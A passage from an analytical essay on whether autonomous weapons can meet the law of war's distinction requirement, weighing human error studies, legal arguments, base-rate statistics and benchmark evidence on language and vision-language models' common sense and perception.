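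The experiments Heller cites suggest that such a mistake is likely. Arne Nieuwenhuys and colleagues made police officers anxious and then had them decide whether to shoot suspects who were either armed or surrendering. Anxiety almost doubled the officers' wrong decisions, and they shot about one surrendering suspect in five. In a study of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets, 59 per cent were willing to follow an order to shoot at people whom nobody had positively identified as combatants. Jessica Witt and James Brockmole found that holding a gun made students more likely to see guns in other people's hands.

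Similar errors happen in war. In 2021 an American drone strike in Afghanistan killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The general who investigated blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The military was expecting a suicide attack from a car of that make and model, and the drone's operators discounted signs that this was a different car. Training may not help much, since experienced officers in a simulation of air defence at sea showed the same biases as trainees.

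All this makes the human standard lower than critics tend to assume, but it does not show that machines meet it, because none of these experiments tested a machine on the same scenes. Heller's figures for machines come from easier tasks. One system sorted photographs of consumer goods with 94.78 per cent accuracy, and a security scanner recognised certain types of weapon with nearly 95 per cent certainty. Heller takes both figures from Winter, who concluded that this kind of recognition was not enough.

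Heller also concedes that if the toy guns look real and the mother shouts nothing informative, there is "no question" that a human would be better at recognising play. In 2023 he thought that a machine with common sense would probably require artificial general intelligence, which he put decades away. But he argues that soldiers rarely need this ability and often fail to use it when they do.

His evidence is also a problem for Amodei's condition of proper oversight. People who supervise automated systems tend to accept the system's output, especially when they are short of time. Expertise and warnings that the system may be wrong don't eliminate this tendency, and it grows as the system becomes more accurate. A human supervisor might therefore approve most of a weapon's mistakes.

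### Whether the errors are alike

Critics can reply that even if machines made fewer errors than soldiers, their errors would be different in kind and perhaps worse. Schieman notes that soldiers who break the laws of war nearly always understand what the law requires. Their failures also have familiar causes. An officer knows that exhausted and frightened soldiers shoot too readily, and can rest them or keep them away from a checkpoint. Trained networks are often brittle. Something as minor as a change of camera angle can make them fail, and an officer cannot plan around such a weakness until someone has found it.

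The number of attacks matters as well as the error rate. Suppose soldiers wrongly kill someone in four of every hundred engagements, and machines do so in two. If machines are so cheap and safe to send that the army fights five hundred engagements instead of one hundred, wrongful killings rise from four to ten. Heller accepts a version of this worry. He thinks the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons is that they will make it easier for democracies to go to war, though he adds that this objection applies to most weapons of the past century.

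Machines may also be more likely than soldiers to make the same errors at the same time. If each of a hundred soldiers misreads 2 per cent of scenes, but not the same ones, and all of them come across a woman carrying a broom at dusk, about two will take it for a rifle. If a hundred drones run identical software that also misreads 2 per cent of scenes, and brooms at dusk are among those scenes, nearly all the drones will make the mistake. The average error rate is the same, but no drone is likely to get it right and contradict the others. An enemy who discovers such a flaw can also exploit it repeatedly.

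Human errors are correlated too, because soldiers share briefings, orders and fears. In the mistaken engagement that Ramos describes, the snipers and the machine-gun team agreed. In 2015 the US military attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan, killing dozens of civilians. It had taken the hospital's arches as confirmation that the building was a Taliban base, but Heller reports that such arches are common in the region.

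Engineers can correct a shared software fault across a whole fleet, whereas Heller finds little evidence that training can rid soldiers of these biases. But an update can also introduce a new fault everywhere at once. Whether correlated errors make the machines worse than soldiers therefore depends largely on how many attacks happen before somebody notices the pattern.

### What the law requires of a weapon

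Nathan Wood, a researcher in military ethics at Hamburg University of Technology, thinks the usual objection misunderstands the law. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, he argues that distinction governs attacks, and that people, not weapons, carry out attacks. A bomb cannot tell combatants from civilians, so whoever drops it has to choose the target carefully. On Wood's view, the same applies to an autonomous weapon, so its commander must know what it does badly and not use it where that weakness would make the attack unlawful.

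Wood also denies that the law requires mind-reading. Guarini and Bello had argued that telling fighters from civilians often means working out what people intend. But Protocol I protects a fighter who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender, so the fighter has to make the intention plain. Soldiers do this by laying down their arms and raising their hands, or by showing a white flag. A pilot can waggle the aircraft's wings, and a ship's crew can lower its flag. A machine would need to recognise these signs, not the thoughts behind them, and Wood says that some weapons can already recognise some of them.

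Heller makes the same argument and extends it to fighters who only pretend to surrender. An attacker must spare them until they do something hostile, such as reaching for a rifle. Soldiers have fallen for this trick for centuries, so the weakness is not unique to machines.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow, whom Heller quotes, replies that the signs of surrender vary between countries and types of unit, so recognising surrender ultimately means recognising an intention. This seems right for unusual cases. A fighter with a shattered arm may manage only to push his rifle away and turn his face to the ground. Protocol I protects anyone who "should be recognized" as out of the fight. A person nearby would probably understand that the fighter was surrendering, but a weapon that checks for raised hands would not detect it.

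In the case of the wounded, Wood relies on the rule that an attacker's conduct is judged on the information reasonably available at the time. Infantry clearing a trench can hear screams and see who has dropped a weapon, but a pilot strafing it can't, so the law requires less of the pilot. Wood applies the same reasoning to autonomous weapons, whose sensors and distance from the target determine what their users can reasonably be expected to recognise.

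This is awkward, because it might seem to let an army reduce its duties by buying worse sensors. Sparrow insists that "we do not owe surrendered combatants any less when we send a robot". Wood could answer that attackers must also take feasible precautions when they choose a weapon, but Protocol I states that duty in terms of sparing civilians, so it protects a wounded fighter less.

Wood's main example concerns where a weapon is used. In it, an enemy command centre in a city usually has five to ten civilians inside, such as cleaners and secretaries, and is important enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small armed drone would kill all the soldiers but only three to five of the civilians, whom it would target because it misidentifies mops as rifles and telephone receivers as pistols. Wood concludes that if the bomb is lawful,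 so is the drone, and that a commander who has both must choose the drone.

The conclusion is plausible for that building, partly because the building limits the damage. If the commander's estimate is wrong and the drone shoots every civilian inside, the result is no worse than bombing the building. On an open street there is no such limit, and the commander has to trust the estimate. Wood writes that a weapon must be "predictable enough for a particular mission", so commanders would still have to judge its performance separately for each mission.

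### Wars without uniforms

When armies wear uniforms, Wood can treat much of distinction as a matter of recognising objects. A weapon looks for a type of tank or a type of uniform, and its commander keeps it away from places where tractors or civilians could be mistaken for either. Distinction is much harder when fighters dress like everyone else, as they did in Iraq and Afghanistan, and the battlefield understanding objection grew largely out of those wars.

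Wood answers that human soldiers can't tell fighters from civilians by sight in these wars either. Under the rule about doubt, both soldiers and autonomous weapons must hold fire until a person takes a direct part in the fighting. He thinks an autonomous weapon could usually detect this by checking whether the person is armed and, if so, whether they are aiming at friendly forces or protected people.

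But Wood concedes that some kinds of participation are hard to detect, including keeping lookout, calling in mortar fire by phone and laying bombs. He says that a cautious weapon would treat these people as civilians until it had conclusive evidence. It would therefore spare the child by the road even if the child was planting a bomb. Sparing the child would be lawful, but the weapon would be of little use to an army that wants to stop bomb-layers.

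Weapons in plain view are not a dependable sign either. Wood notes that in failed states and civil wars many civilians need to carry arms. A shopkeeper might raise a rifle at looters while a patrol stands behind them, and the children with toy guns would also appear to be aiming at a soldier. Wood considers it unlikely that his two checks would pick out people the law protects. Whether he is right depends on how often the software would be wrong in such places, and he gives no error rates for them.

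If the rates are poor, he answers that commanders should not use that weapon there. This concedes much of what the critics want for wars without uniforms, but it limits the use of the weapons rather than banning them. It also relies on commanders to respect the limit when they are short of soldiers and have spare drones.

### Why "reliable" has no single number

Suppose a drone watches 10,000 people in a town, 100 of whom are combatants. Its software flags 95 per cent of the combatants and 2 per cent of the civilians. It therefore flags 95 combatants and 198 of the 9,900 civilians, so about two-thirds of the 293 people it flags are civilians.

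This software classifies 9,797 of the 10,000 people correctly, so a manufacturer could truthfully call it 98 per cent accurate, even though software that never flagged anyone would be 99 per cent accurate.

The wrong flags outnumber the right ones because civilians outnumber combatants by ninety-nine to one. Let *p* be the share of combatants among the people seen, *s* the share of combatants flagged, and *f* the share of civilians flagged. The chance that a flagged person is a combatant is then *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). With the same software, the result changes greatly from place to place:

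| Combatants among 10,000 people | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 95 | 198 | 32 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 950 | 180 | 84 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 8,550 | 20 | 99.8 per cent |

These figures support Wood's point that where a commander uses a weapon matters as much as how good it is. For 95 per cent of its flags in the town to be correct, the software would have to flag no more than about 0.05 per cent of civilians there, a fortieth of the original rate. Establishing a rate that low takes a great many trials.

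Heller illustrates a human bias with a hypothetical case from the RAND Corporation, in which a commander destroys a white Jeep with a black roof because enemy officials are reportedly travelling in one. Most cars in the area fit that description, and the Jeep turns out to be carrying civilians. Anyone who is reassured by a recognition rate of 95 per cent without asking how rare the targets are is making the same mistake.

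Requiring the software to flag a person on two separate looks could help. If its errors on each look were independent, it would flag about 90 combatants and only four civilians. But a program's errors on the same scene are seldom independent, because software that mistakes a mop for a rifle in one frame will probably do so in the next.

Engineers can also raise the threshold, the amount of evidence the software needs before it flags someone. That spares more civilians but misses more combatants, who may go on to kill soldiers or other civilians. Heller describes experiments in which Joshua Correll and colleagues asked police officers to decide quickly whether to shoot men holding guns or harmless objects. The officers could tell the objects apart equally well whatever the man's race, but their threshold for shooting was lower if he was Black. Someone has to choose a machine's threshold, and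 no test can establish how many missed combatants are worth one dead civilian.

A fair comparison with soldiers would therefore need both error rates for both of them, in the same place and with the same information. Once people have settled how much risk to accept, these are the main factual questions on which the three positions turn:

- When soldiers and machines judge the same scenes, how often does each attack someone protected, and how often does each miss a real threat? The soldiers would have to be as tired and frightened as they are in combat.
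- Does a model that reasons well on familiar tests also do well when a scene changes slightly, or when it is unlike anything in the training data?
- Can a weapon detect that a scene is unclear and hold fire, without holding fire so often that it is useless?
- Do error rates measured before deployment stay the same with combat sensors, among people whose dress and gestures are unfamiliar, and against an enemy who is trying to deceive the weapon?
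- How much of a given war can a weapon fight by relying on plain signs such as uniforms, raised hands and gunfire, and how much depends on working out what somebody intends?
- How often do copies of the same software make the same mistake, compared with soldiers in the same unit, and how quickly does anyone notice?
- Can the models that perform best run on the computer inside the weapon?

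## What tests of common sense in text show

Most tests of machine common sense use short written multiple-choice questions. When machines failed these tests, critics could easily defend the premise that machines lack common sense. The best language models now pass most of them, so the case for the premise depends on what the tests measure.

### The Winograd schemas

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made of sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." The reader has to say what "it" refers to. The answer is the trophy, but if "small" replaces "large", the answer is the suitcase. Levesque called such a pair of sentences a Winograd schema, after Terry Winograd, who wrote an early example in 1972.

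Grammar does not settle what "it" refers to. A program that always picks the nearest noun gets only one sentence of each pair right, so it does no better than guessing. Levesque also excluded pairs that word association could solve. He would have rejected a sentence about a racing car passing a school bus because it was going so fast, since "racing car" and "fast" often appear together. The remaining sentences seemed to require knowledge of the world, such as that a thing fits in a container only if it is smaller than the container. Some required knowledge of people. If Bob paid for Charlie's education and Charlie acts as though it never happened, then "he is very hurt" is about Bob and "he is very ungrateful" is about Charlie.

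*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how quickly programs came to do well on the test. At its only competition, in 2016, the best of six programs scored 58 per cent on a related set of sentences from books and magazines. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance score on the original sentences to 2018, at 57.1 per cent. Kocijan's system reached 72.5 per cent in May 2019, and another team reached 90.1 per cent that November, compared with about 95 per cent for people.

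The successful programs were language models, and nobody had given them rules about sizes and containers. In the simplest version of the method, a program replaces "it" with each candidate and compares the probabilities the network assigns to the two sentences. "The trophy doesn't fit because the trophy is too large" should be more probable than the same sentence with "the suitcase is too large". The best systems also had extra training on thousands of similar sentences written by paid online workers.

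In 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis, who wrote most of the schemas, that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no understanding. Kocijan and colleagues concluded that he was right. They note that when models chose the correct answer, they often could not pick the correct explanation for it. They also argue that a few hundred sentences about pronouns cannot cover everything people mean by common sense. That point still holds, although some of their complaints about language models fit the models of 2022 better than those of 2026.

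### Everyday objects and everyday people

Later tests had thousands of questions and covered more of daily life. *PIQA* (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2019) tested knowledge of physical things. One item offers two ways to make an outdoor pillow: blow into a tin can and tie it with a rubber band, or do the same with a rubbish bag. People chose correctly 95 per cent of the time, and the best model of 2019 did so 77 per cent of the time.

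Bisk and colleagues thought this knowledge would be hard to learn from text because people rarely write down what everybody knows, for example that a toothpick is a bad tool for applying eyeshadow. But they also expected that models trained on enough of the web might eventually do better than people on their test.

*SocialIQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) tests common sense about social situations with about 38,000 questions. In one, Alex has spilled food all over the floor, and the model must choose whether Alex will want to taste it, mop it up or run around in it. People agreed with the answer key 84 per cent of the time, compared with 64.5 per cent for the best model. The model's mistakes included confusing one person's feelings with another's, as when Alex beat the older and stronger Aubrey at arm wrestling and the model attributed the loser's feelings to Alex.

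Models have improved greatly since then. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test in the same style by more than 350 researchers in over 100 languages, found that leading models do well overall but much worse in some languages. *ZenGen* (2026) tested social common sense in twenty models, which averaged 94 per cent on questions with a single correct choice. The full test was much harder because it included other kinds of question, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 72 per cent overall.

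Multiple choice is easier partly because someone has already thought of the possibilities. A model choosing between "playing", "hiding", "injured" and "planting a bomb" only has to rank four descriptions of the child by the road. It may rank them well and still be wrong if the child is looking for a dropped coin. Soldiers have to think of possibilities like that themselves, without a list to choose from.

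### What another person believes

Psychologists use false-belief tasks to test children for part of the ability that Guarini and Bello said soldiers need. In a typical task, a bag full of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam, who has never looked inside, finds the bag and reads the label. A child who understands that Sam can be wrong will say that Sam expects chocolate, even though the child knows the bag contains popcorn.

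Early in 2023 the Stanford psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that language models could solve such tasks. The psychologist Tomer Ullman soon replied in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. Ullman made the bag transparent, so Sam could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still predicted that Sam would expect chocolate. It predicted the same when Sam could not read the label. The model had apparently learned how such stories usually go and missed the detail that changed the answer.

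Kosinski's final version, published in 2024, was much stricter. It had forty tasks, each with a false-belief story, three similar stories in which the character was not mistaken, and reversed versions of all four. A model had to get all eight right to pass the task. GPT-3.5 passed 20 per cent of the tasks and GPT-4 passed 75 per cent, about the level of six-year-old children. So part of what Ullman had found was a weakness of one generation of models, although GPT-4 still failed a quarter of the tasks.

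*Testing Theory of Mind in Large Language Models and Humans* (2024), by James Strachan and colleagues, compared language models with 1,907 people on tests of irony, hints, false beliefs and social blunders. GPT-4 did as well as people or better on most of the tests, but did badly on the blunders. In one story, a visitor tells a woman that her curtains are horrible, not knowing that she has just bought them. When asked whether the visitor knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 tended to answer that the story did not give enough information. When asked whether it was more likely that the visitor knew or didn't know, it usually answered correctly. GPT-4 failed the test by being too cautious, which is much less of a fault in a weapon that must treat people as civilians when their status is in doubt.

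More recent models still do relatively poorly at theory of mind when they have to act on it. *LUDIUS* (2026) tested models, including some of the newest, by having them control household robots that deal with residents. Average pass rates were about 88 per cent for handling ambiguous instructions and for understanding what people mean beyond their literal words. Theory of mind averaged 66 per cent across six models and ranked fourteenth of fifteen skills. Unlike an enemy, the residents were not trying to deceive the robot.

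### Why a high score can mislead

Researchers usually publish their test questions, which can then end up in models' training data, so a model may recall an answer without working it out. Kocijan and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis by Yanai Elazar and others that attributed part of the apparent progress on Winograd schemas to such leakage. When Elazar's team corrected for this and other faults, the models' scores fell considerably.

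Arithmetic provides a cleaner test of whether models score well because they saw the questions in training. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote more than a thousand new school problems to match a popular published set in style and difficulty. Some models did up to 8 per cent worse on the new problems, and models that could more readily reproduce the old problems tended to drop more. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Such leakage is therefore a real problem, but it is unlikely to explain most of what the best models can do.

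Shortcuts in the wording are a different fault, because they can help a model even with questions it has never processed. Sap and colleagues tested for them by showing models only the three answers, without the story or question. Guessing would score 33.3 per cent, but their best model scored 45.5 per cent. With the story and question restored, it scored 66 per cent on the same set, so it achieved more than a third of its lead over guessing without any situation to reason about. The researchers had tried to prevent this by using wrong answers that were correct for other questions about the same story. Winograd schemas also had shortcuts, despite Levesque's precautions. Paul Trichelair and colleagues found that word association could solve 37 of 273 sentences. In one, a tree falls through a roof and "it" has to be repaired. Word association points to the roof, because people talk about repairing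 roofs far more often than trees.

Sap's model trained on 33,000 questions written by the same workers who wrote the test, so it had ample opportunity to learn their habits. A model that has not trained on those questions has less opportunity. Even so, a high score may not carry over to other tasks. In August 2026, *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) was still examining whether scores on PIQA, Social IQa and two similar tests predict performance elsewhere.

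An average can also hide rare failures, even on a test with no leaks or shortcuts. Suppose a model badly misreads one kind of scene that turns up once in 10,000. A test of 2,000 scenes drawn at random has about an 82 per cent chance of containing no such scene, and the model could then score 100 per cent. As a rough statistical rule, a system that makes no errors in *n* independent trials could still have a true error rate as high as 3/*n*. Showing that the drone watching the town wrongly flags no more than 0.05 per cent of civilians would therefore take some 6,000 civilians in a row without a wrong flag. The Social IQa test set has 2,224 questions, and people disagree with its answer key on about one in six of them.

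### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently models answer questions that people find easy. The exam has 544 questions. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 228 are in text alone and 316 include an image. One image question shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, and those in each family set the same underlying task with different wording, objects or layout.

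The five best of eighteen models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. A stricter measure gave credit for a family of questions only if the model answered all four versions correctly on each of four attempts, sixteen correct answers in all. On that measure the same five averaged 86 per cent, and the weakest of the eighteen scored 19 per cent. When one success in four attempts was enough, the five best solved every family, so they were able to answer the questions they sometimes got wrong.

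*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, was right 97.8 per cent of the time on one try. If its mistakes had fallen at random, its chance of sixteen correct answers in a row would have been 0.978¹⁶, or about 70 per cent. It succeeded with 92.4 per cent of families. Its mistakes were therefore concentrated in about ten of the 136 families, whereas random mistakes would have affected about forty.

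If a weapon's software failures cluster, they are easier to map, so a commander can learn where not to use the software. But a second look or a second drone with the same software is unlikely to catch them.

Kelly and colleagues kept an original question in the exam only if at least one of five leading models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, so the results overstate how often models fail at simple things in general. According to Faisal, at least three of four human raters answered each original question correctly, and the raters averaged 90.8 per cent on a single attempt. The best models scored higher than that on a single attempt across the whole exam. Nobody has reported how often one person would get sixteen such answers right in a row, which a fair comparison with soldiers would need.

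The exam also tests little of what the critics mean by common sense. Only four of its 136 families test common-sense and physical reasoning, and two test reasoning about causes, perhaps because the researchers could find few such questions that leading models still got wrong. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of wrong answers, and most of these were misjudged positions and paths or miscounted objects. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with these than with text. The results are therefore fairly reassuring about models' ability to reason from written descriptions, but less so about their ability to describe a picture correctly.

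### Whether language models have removed the frame problem

Dennett's robot R2D1 froze because it tried to sort the relevant from the irrelevant one item at a time. For each word fragment it produces, a language model instead gives every earlier fragment in the text a weight that determines how much that fragment affects the result. Engineers call this step attention, and training sets the numbers that produce the weights. What the model has learned about suitcases or bombs is spread across the same numbers, and no step goes through it fact by fact. The amount of calculation depends on the size of the model and the length of the text, not on how many facts might matter.

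In 2015, Klincewicz thought hybrids were more promising than purely associative networks. In a hybrid, fast parallel networks would sort information by relevance and pass it to a system that reasons with symbols. He expected a solution to need many search procedures, each designed for a type of situation, such as a hostage rescue or a fight in dense forest. Language models have got much further without such procedures than he expected. They slightly resemble his hybrid when they write out intermediate steps, except that one network does both the sorting and the reasoning.

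Writing out steps brings back a mild version of what the philosopher Jerry Fodor called Hamlet's problem, "when to stop thinking". A model can go on reasoning about a simple question long after it has the answer. But developers can set a limit, after which the model must answer with whatever it has worked out so far. At worst, it then answers without thinking enough, much as Dennett's robot R1 acted too hastily.

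The more serious worry is that models sometimes give the wrong weight to a detail. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, whatever the size of the kiwis, but some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Accuracy fell for every model tested, in the worst case by 65 per cent. In Ullman's transparent bag example, a model made the opposite mistake and gave too little weight to a detail that mattered.

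These seem to be failures of relevance, which is what the frame problem is about. But more knowledge would have made R2D1 slower, because it would have had more to rule out. Training language models on more text has generally made them better at picking out what matters, and GPT-4 passed many belief tasks that GPT-3.5 had failed. People make mistakes of relevance too, as the drone operators in Afghanistan did. Because of language models, the frame problem is no longer a reason to think that machines must either freeze or act blindly. The models still make mistakes, but testers can measure how often and developers can reduce the rate.

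The philosophical problem is not quite solved, because Wheeler's version requires an explanation. Language models show that a physical system can be sensitive to context, at least to a large degree, but nobody can yet explain in detail how a particular network treats the transparency of a bag as relevant and the size of a kiwi as irrelevant. This also matters in practice, because without such an explanation it is hard to predict which detail will cause the model's next error.

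Written tests also make it easier to tell which details are relevant than it is in life. The sentence about the trophy leaves out the colour of the carpet, the weather and the owner's name. Suppose a tester writes that a boy is crouching by a road with a spade and a tray of seedlings beside him, and that his mother is watering a row of beans. Almost any current model would conclude that he is probably gardening. But much of the task is picking out the boy, the spade, the seedlings and the mother from everything in view, and the tester has already done that. If the tester had overlooked the seedlings, the model could not have taken them into account.

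### What is left of the premise

The blanket claim that today's machines lack common sense is no longer true. Given a short written account of an everyday situation, the best models usually work out what is going on, and leaked test questions and shortcuts do not explain enough of their success to make the claim true. Critics such as Sharkey, who allowed for unforeseen developments in a footnote, have reason to revise this part of their case, though the in-principle objections are unaffected.

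The evidence still supports a narrower premise, that machines do not yet have common sense dependable enough to decide whom to attack. That evidence is strongest on reasoning about what other people know and intend, which matters most to the objection. An average of 66 per cent in reasoning about cooperative residents in a home is a poor basis for trusting a model with a frightened mother at a checkpoint. But the narrower premise supports a weaker conclusion than the original premise did, namely that armies should not let these models choose targets now. It would not support even that if error rates fell far enough under conditions close enough to combat.

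## What vision-language models miss in images and video

A weapon with a camera has to identify the boy, the spade and the seedlings from the image, without a written description. Vision-language models have been much worse at this than at reasoning about text. They have improved a great deal since 2024, though unevenly.

### From picture to tokens

Software usually shrinks a picture to a size the model accepts. The image encoder then divides it into patches, often 14 or 16 pixels across, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. The encoder mixes information between patches, so the numbers for a patch of sleeve also reflect the arm inside it. A small network then converts the lists into tokens, the form in which a language model takes in word fragments, and the language model processes these together with the question.

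Detail can disappear at several of these steps. Suppose a drone's picture is 1,000 pixels wide and covers 100 metres of ground. A crouching child less than a metre across takes up fewer than ten pixels, so the whole child, hands included, may fit into one patch. Even less detail remains when the software shrinks the picture, and darkness or a thermal camera makes the problem worse. Zooming in helps, but a person or program must first decide where to zoom.

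Video produces so many tokens that software often gives a model only some of the frames. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used at most 500 frames for models that could not take whole videos. Five hundred frames from a half-hour recording are 3.6 seconds apart, so a man could drop a rifle and pick it up again between two frames.

Captions are another cause, because people who post a photograph of a market seldom write how many stalls it has or which woman is on the left. Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024), in *Vision language models are blind*, note that even people struggle to describe the exact size and position of a shape in words. They also point out that in most models the encoder processes the picture without using the question, so it extracts the same information about the child's hands whether or not anyone has asked about them.

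The encoder often keeps visual information that the model fails to use in its answers. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the encoder output of two small models. The classifiers could tell whether two circles overlapped, or how often two lines crossed, with at least 99.47 per cent accuracy, but the language models failed to turn the same output into correct answers. Developers may be able to fix that with more training, but no training can recover the detail of a hand that has shrunk to a single pixel.

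### Who is holding the object

Two people are crouching close together by the road, with a long thin object between them. To tell who is holding it, a model has to work out where each person's hands and body are relative to the object.

*BLINK* (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested such abilities with 3,807 multiple-choice questions, most of which people can answer at a glance. In one kind, circles mark two points in a photograph and the task is to pick the one closer to the camera. Across the whole test, people averaged 95.7 per cent and the best model, GPT-4V, scored 51.3 per cent, while guessing would have scored 38.1. On questions about position, such as whether a bed is to the right of a table, people scored 98.3 per cent and GPT-4V scored 72.0, while guessing would have scored 50.

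Fu and colleagues also replaced the pictures with detailed captions and gave these to a text-only model. It did better on MMBench, an established test of vision-language models, than GPT-4V had done with the pictures, but no better than guessing on BLINK. High scores on tests like MMBench had therefore shown mainly that models could name what was in a picture.

About two-thirds of the gap on BLINK has since closed. ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0*, which compares the Chinese company's models with rivals, reports a score of 79.5 per cent for its best model, Seed2.0 Pro. The comparison leaves out newer models such as GPT-6 and Gemini 4.

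*Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) sets a harder test using video, with more than 5,000 questions about 288 recordings of indoor spaces, covering distances, directions, routes and sizes. Numerical answers earn a tenth of a mark for each of ten error limits, from 5 to 50 per cent, that they stay within. If the correct answer is 5 metres, for example, an estimate of 4.4 metres is off by 12 per cent, which is within eight of the limits and earns 0.8. People averaged 79 per cent, and the best model scored 33 points lower. People lost most of their marks on measurements, and scored between 94 and 100 per cent on questions about layout and order.

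Prompting the models to reason step by step did not help on average. The researchers attributed about 71 per cent of a sample of the best model's errors to spatial reasoning rather than failures to recognise objects. In one error, the camera panned right from a bed to a window, and the model answered that someone walking from the door to the bed would have to turn right to face the window, when the correct answer was left.

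Later scores on this test reach 67.5 per cent, according to *SpatialDuet* (2026), so about two-thirds of this gap has closed too. Some of that progress is doubtful, because *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) showed that models can answer part of the test from patterns in the questions, without the video. Cambrian-S, a family of models that includes one of the top scorers, was among the two best at this.

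Results for newer models depend heavily on the type of question. In *Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026), GPT-6 Astra correctly answered about 92 per cent of questions on depth and 93 per cent on relative position, but only 27 per cent on distance. No model in that comparison exceeded 34 per cent on distance. *Show, Don't Tell* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored 61 per cent on a range of spatial tasks, against 88 for people, and that the main difficulty was keeping track of spatial relations from one viewpoint to another. In *OVO-S-Bench* (2026), where the video arrives as a live stream, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59 per cent and people 92. Most systems did worst at mapping the scene independently of the camera's position.

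Longer reasoning helps somewhat with images, but *BLINK-Twice* (2025) found that it still depends on what the model first extracted from the picture. If the model misidentifies who is holding an object, reasoning about the supposed holder's motives will not help.

In the roadside scene, a leading model could probably tell which of the two people is nearer the object. It would be less reliable at judging whether the child is hiding, because that depends on whether the wall blocks the view from the road, and the drone's camera views the scene from above, at a different position.

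### How many people are behind the wall

Counting people requires telling them apart, and models used to be poor at this even with plain shapes. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues set models seven tasks, including judging whether two circles overlap, counting rings like those in the Olympic logo, and naming the letter circled in red in a word. The researchers expected people to score 100 per cent. Four leading models averaged 58 per cent, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 78. Accuracy rose, in some cases to nearly 100 per cent, when the researchers moved the shapes further apart. Models built to reason at length did no better than ordinary ones.

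This gap has almost closed for some models. ByteDance Seed reports scores of 98.6 per cent for Seed2.0 Pro and 97.5 for Gemini 3 Pro, but only 77.2 for Claude Opus 4.5. Programs can draw such shapes in unlimited numbers, so developers may have trained their models on many similar pictures. The scores are weaker evidence of whether a model can tell apart two people whose outlines overlap in a dusty street.

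Models have more difficulty with pictures that contradict what is usual. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) gave birds a third leg and mammals a fifth, added a stripe to the Adidas logo and removed pieces from chessboards. Five leading models answered every question about the original pictures correctly but averaged 17 per cent on the altered ones, and only 2 per cent on animal legs. About three-quarters of their answers on the altered pictures would have been right for the unaltered versions. People working against a time limit scored between about 45 and 96 per cent.

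Removing the background raised the models' accuracy by 21 points, which suggests that the familiar setting had helped trigger the usual answer. Longer reasoning raised accuracy to about 40 per cent on some questions, but still longer reasoning was associated with lower scores.

Progress since then varies greatly by developer. ByteDance Seed reports scores on this test of 77.4 per cent for Seed2.0 Pro, 50.6 for Gemini 3 Pro, 28 for GPT-5.2 and 21.4 for Claude Opus 4.5. The best model has closed most of the gap with humans, even at the top of the human range, while others have closed very little.

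A newer test suggests that the weakness is still common. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) uses 554 pairs of pictures, each with one normal picture and one that shows an unusual number of something, such as a rabbit with four ears. The majority answer from 25 people was correct for 98.9 per cent of the normal pictures and 97.5 per cent of the altered ones. Sixteen models averaged 91.6 per cent on the normal pictures and 49.5 per cent on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 did best on the normal pictures, at 96.9 per cent, but scored 47.5 per cent on the altered ones. Longer reasoning, tested with four models, added about four points. Warning the models that some pictures were altered helped about as much.

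The size of the effect also depends on the subject. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 answered correctly on 15 per cent of altered pictures in a counting test but 85 per cent of altered pictures from industry. An army would therefore have to measure the effect separately for rifles, raised hands and anything else that matters.

When Alzahrani and colleagues removed a part, the models wrongly gave the usual number about two-thirds of the time, compared with 22 to 36 per cent when they added one. This is worrying because a person's protection can depend on something that is missing, such as the rifle a fighter has just laid down or the arm he would need to fire it. Nobody has shown that the error carries over from animals' legs to soldiers' weapons, but testers should check this early.

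A further problem is that some of the people behind the wall may be out of sight. If two heads show above the wall and a third person's boots stick out at the end, an observer has to infer that at least three people are there. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* tests inferences of this sort with 522 questions about images and videos, such as whether a car would fit between two parked cars, or why someone has stopped running after a bus. The answers are free text, so a model cannot succeed by elimination. Twenty people averaged 93.1 per cent. GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, scored 53.6 per cent with its reasoning effort at maximum. On questions about hidden things, models most often failed by getting a hidden quantity wrong. More reasoning and extra software tools each improved scores only modestly.

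Guo and colleagues attributed 53 per cent of all failures to faulty perception, 41 per cent to faulty inference about what the picture leaves out, and only 5 per cent to faulty logic. The failures were also similar across developers. When five or more models failed a task, typically 80 per cent of them failed for the same reason, so another company's model, used as a check, would often repeat the mistake.

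### Whether the hands rose before the shout

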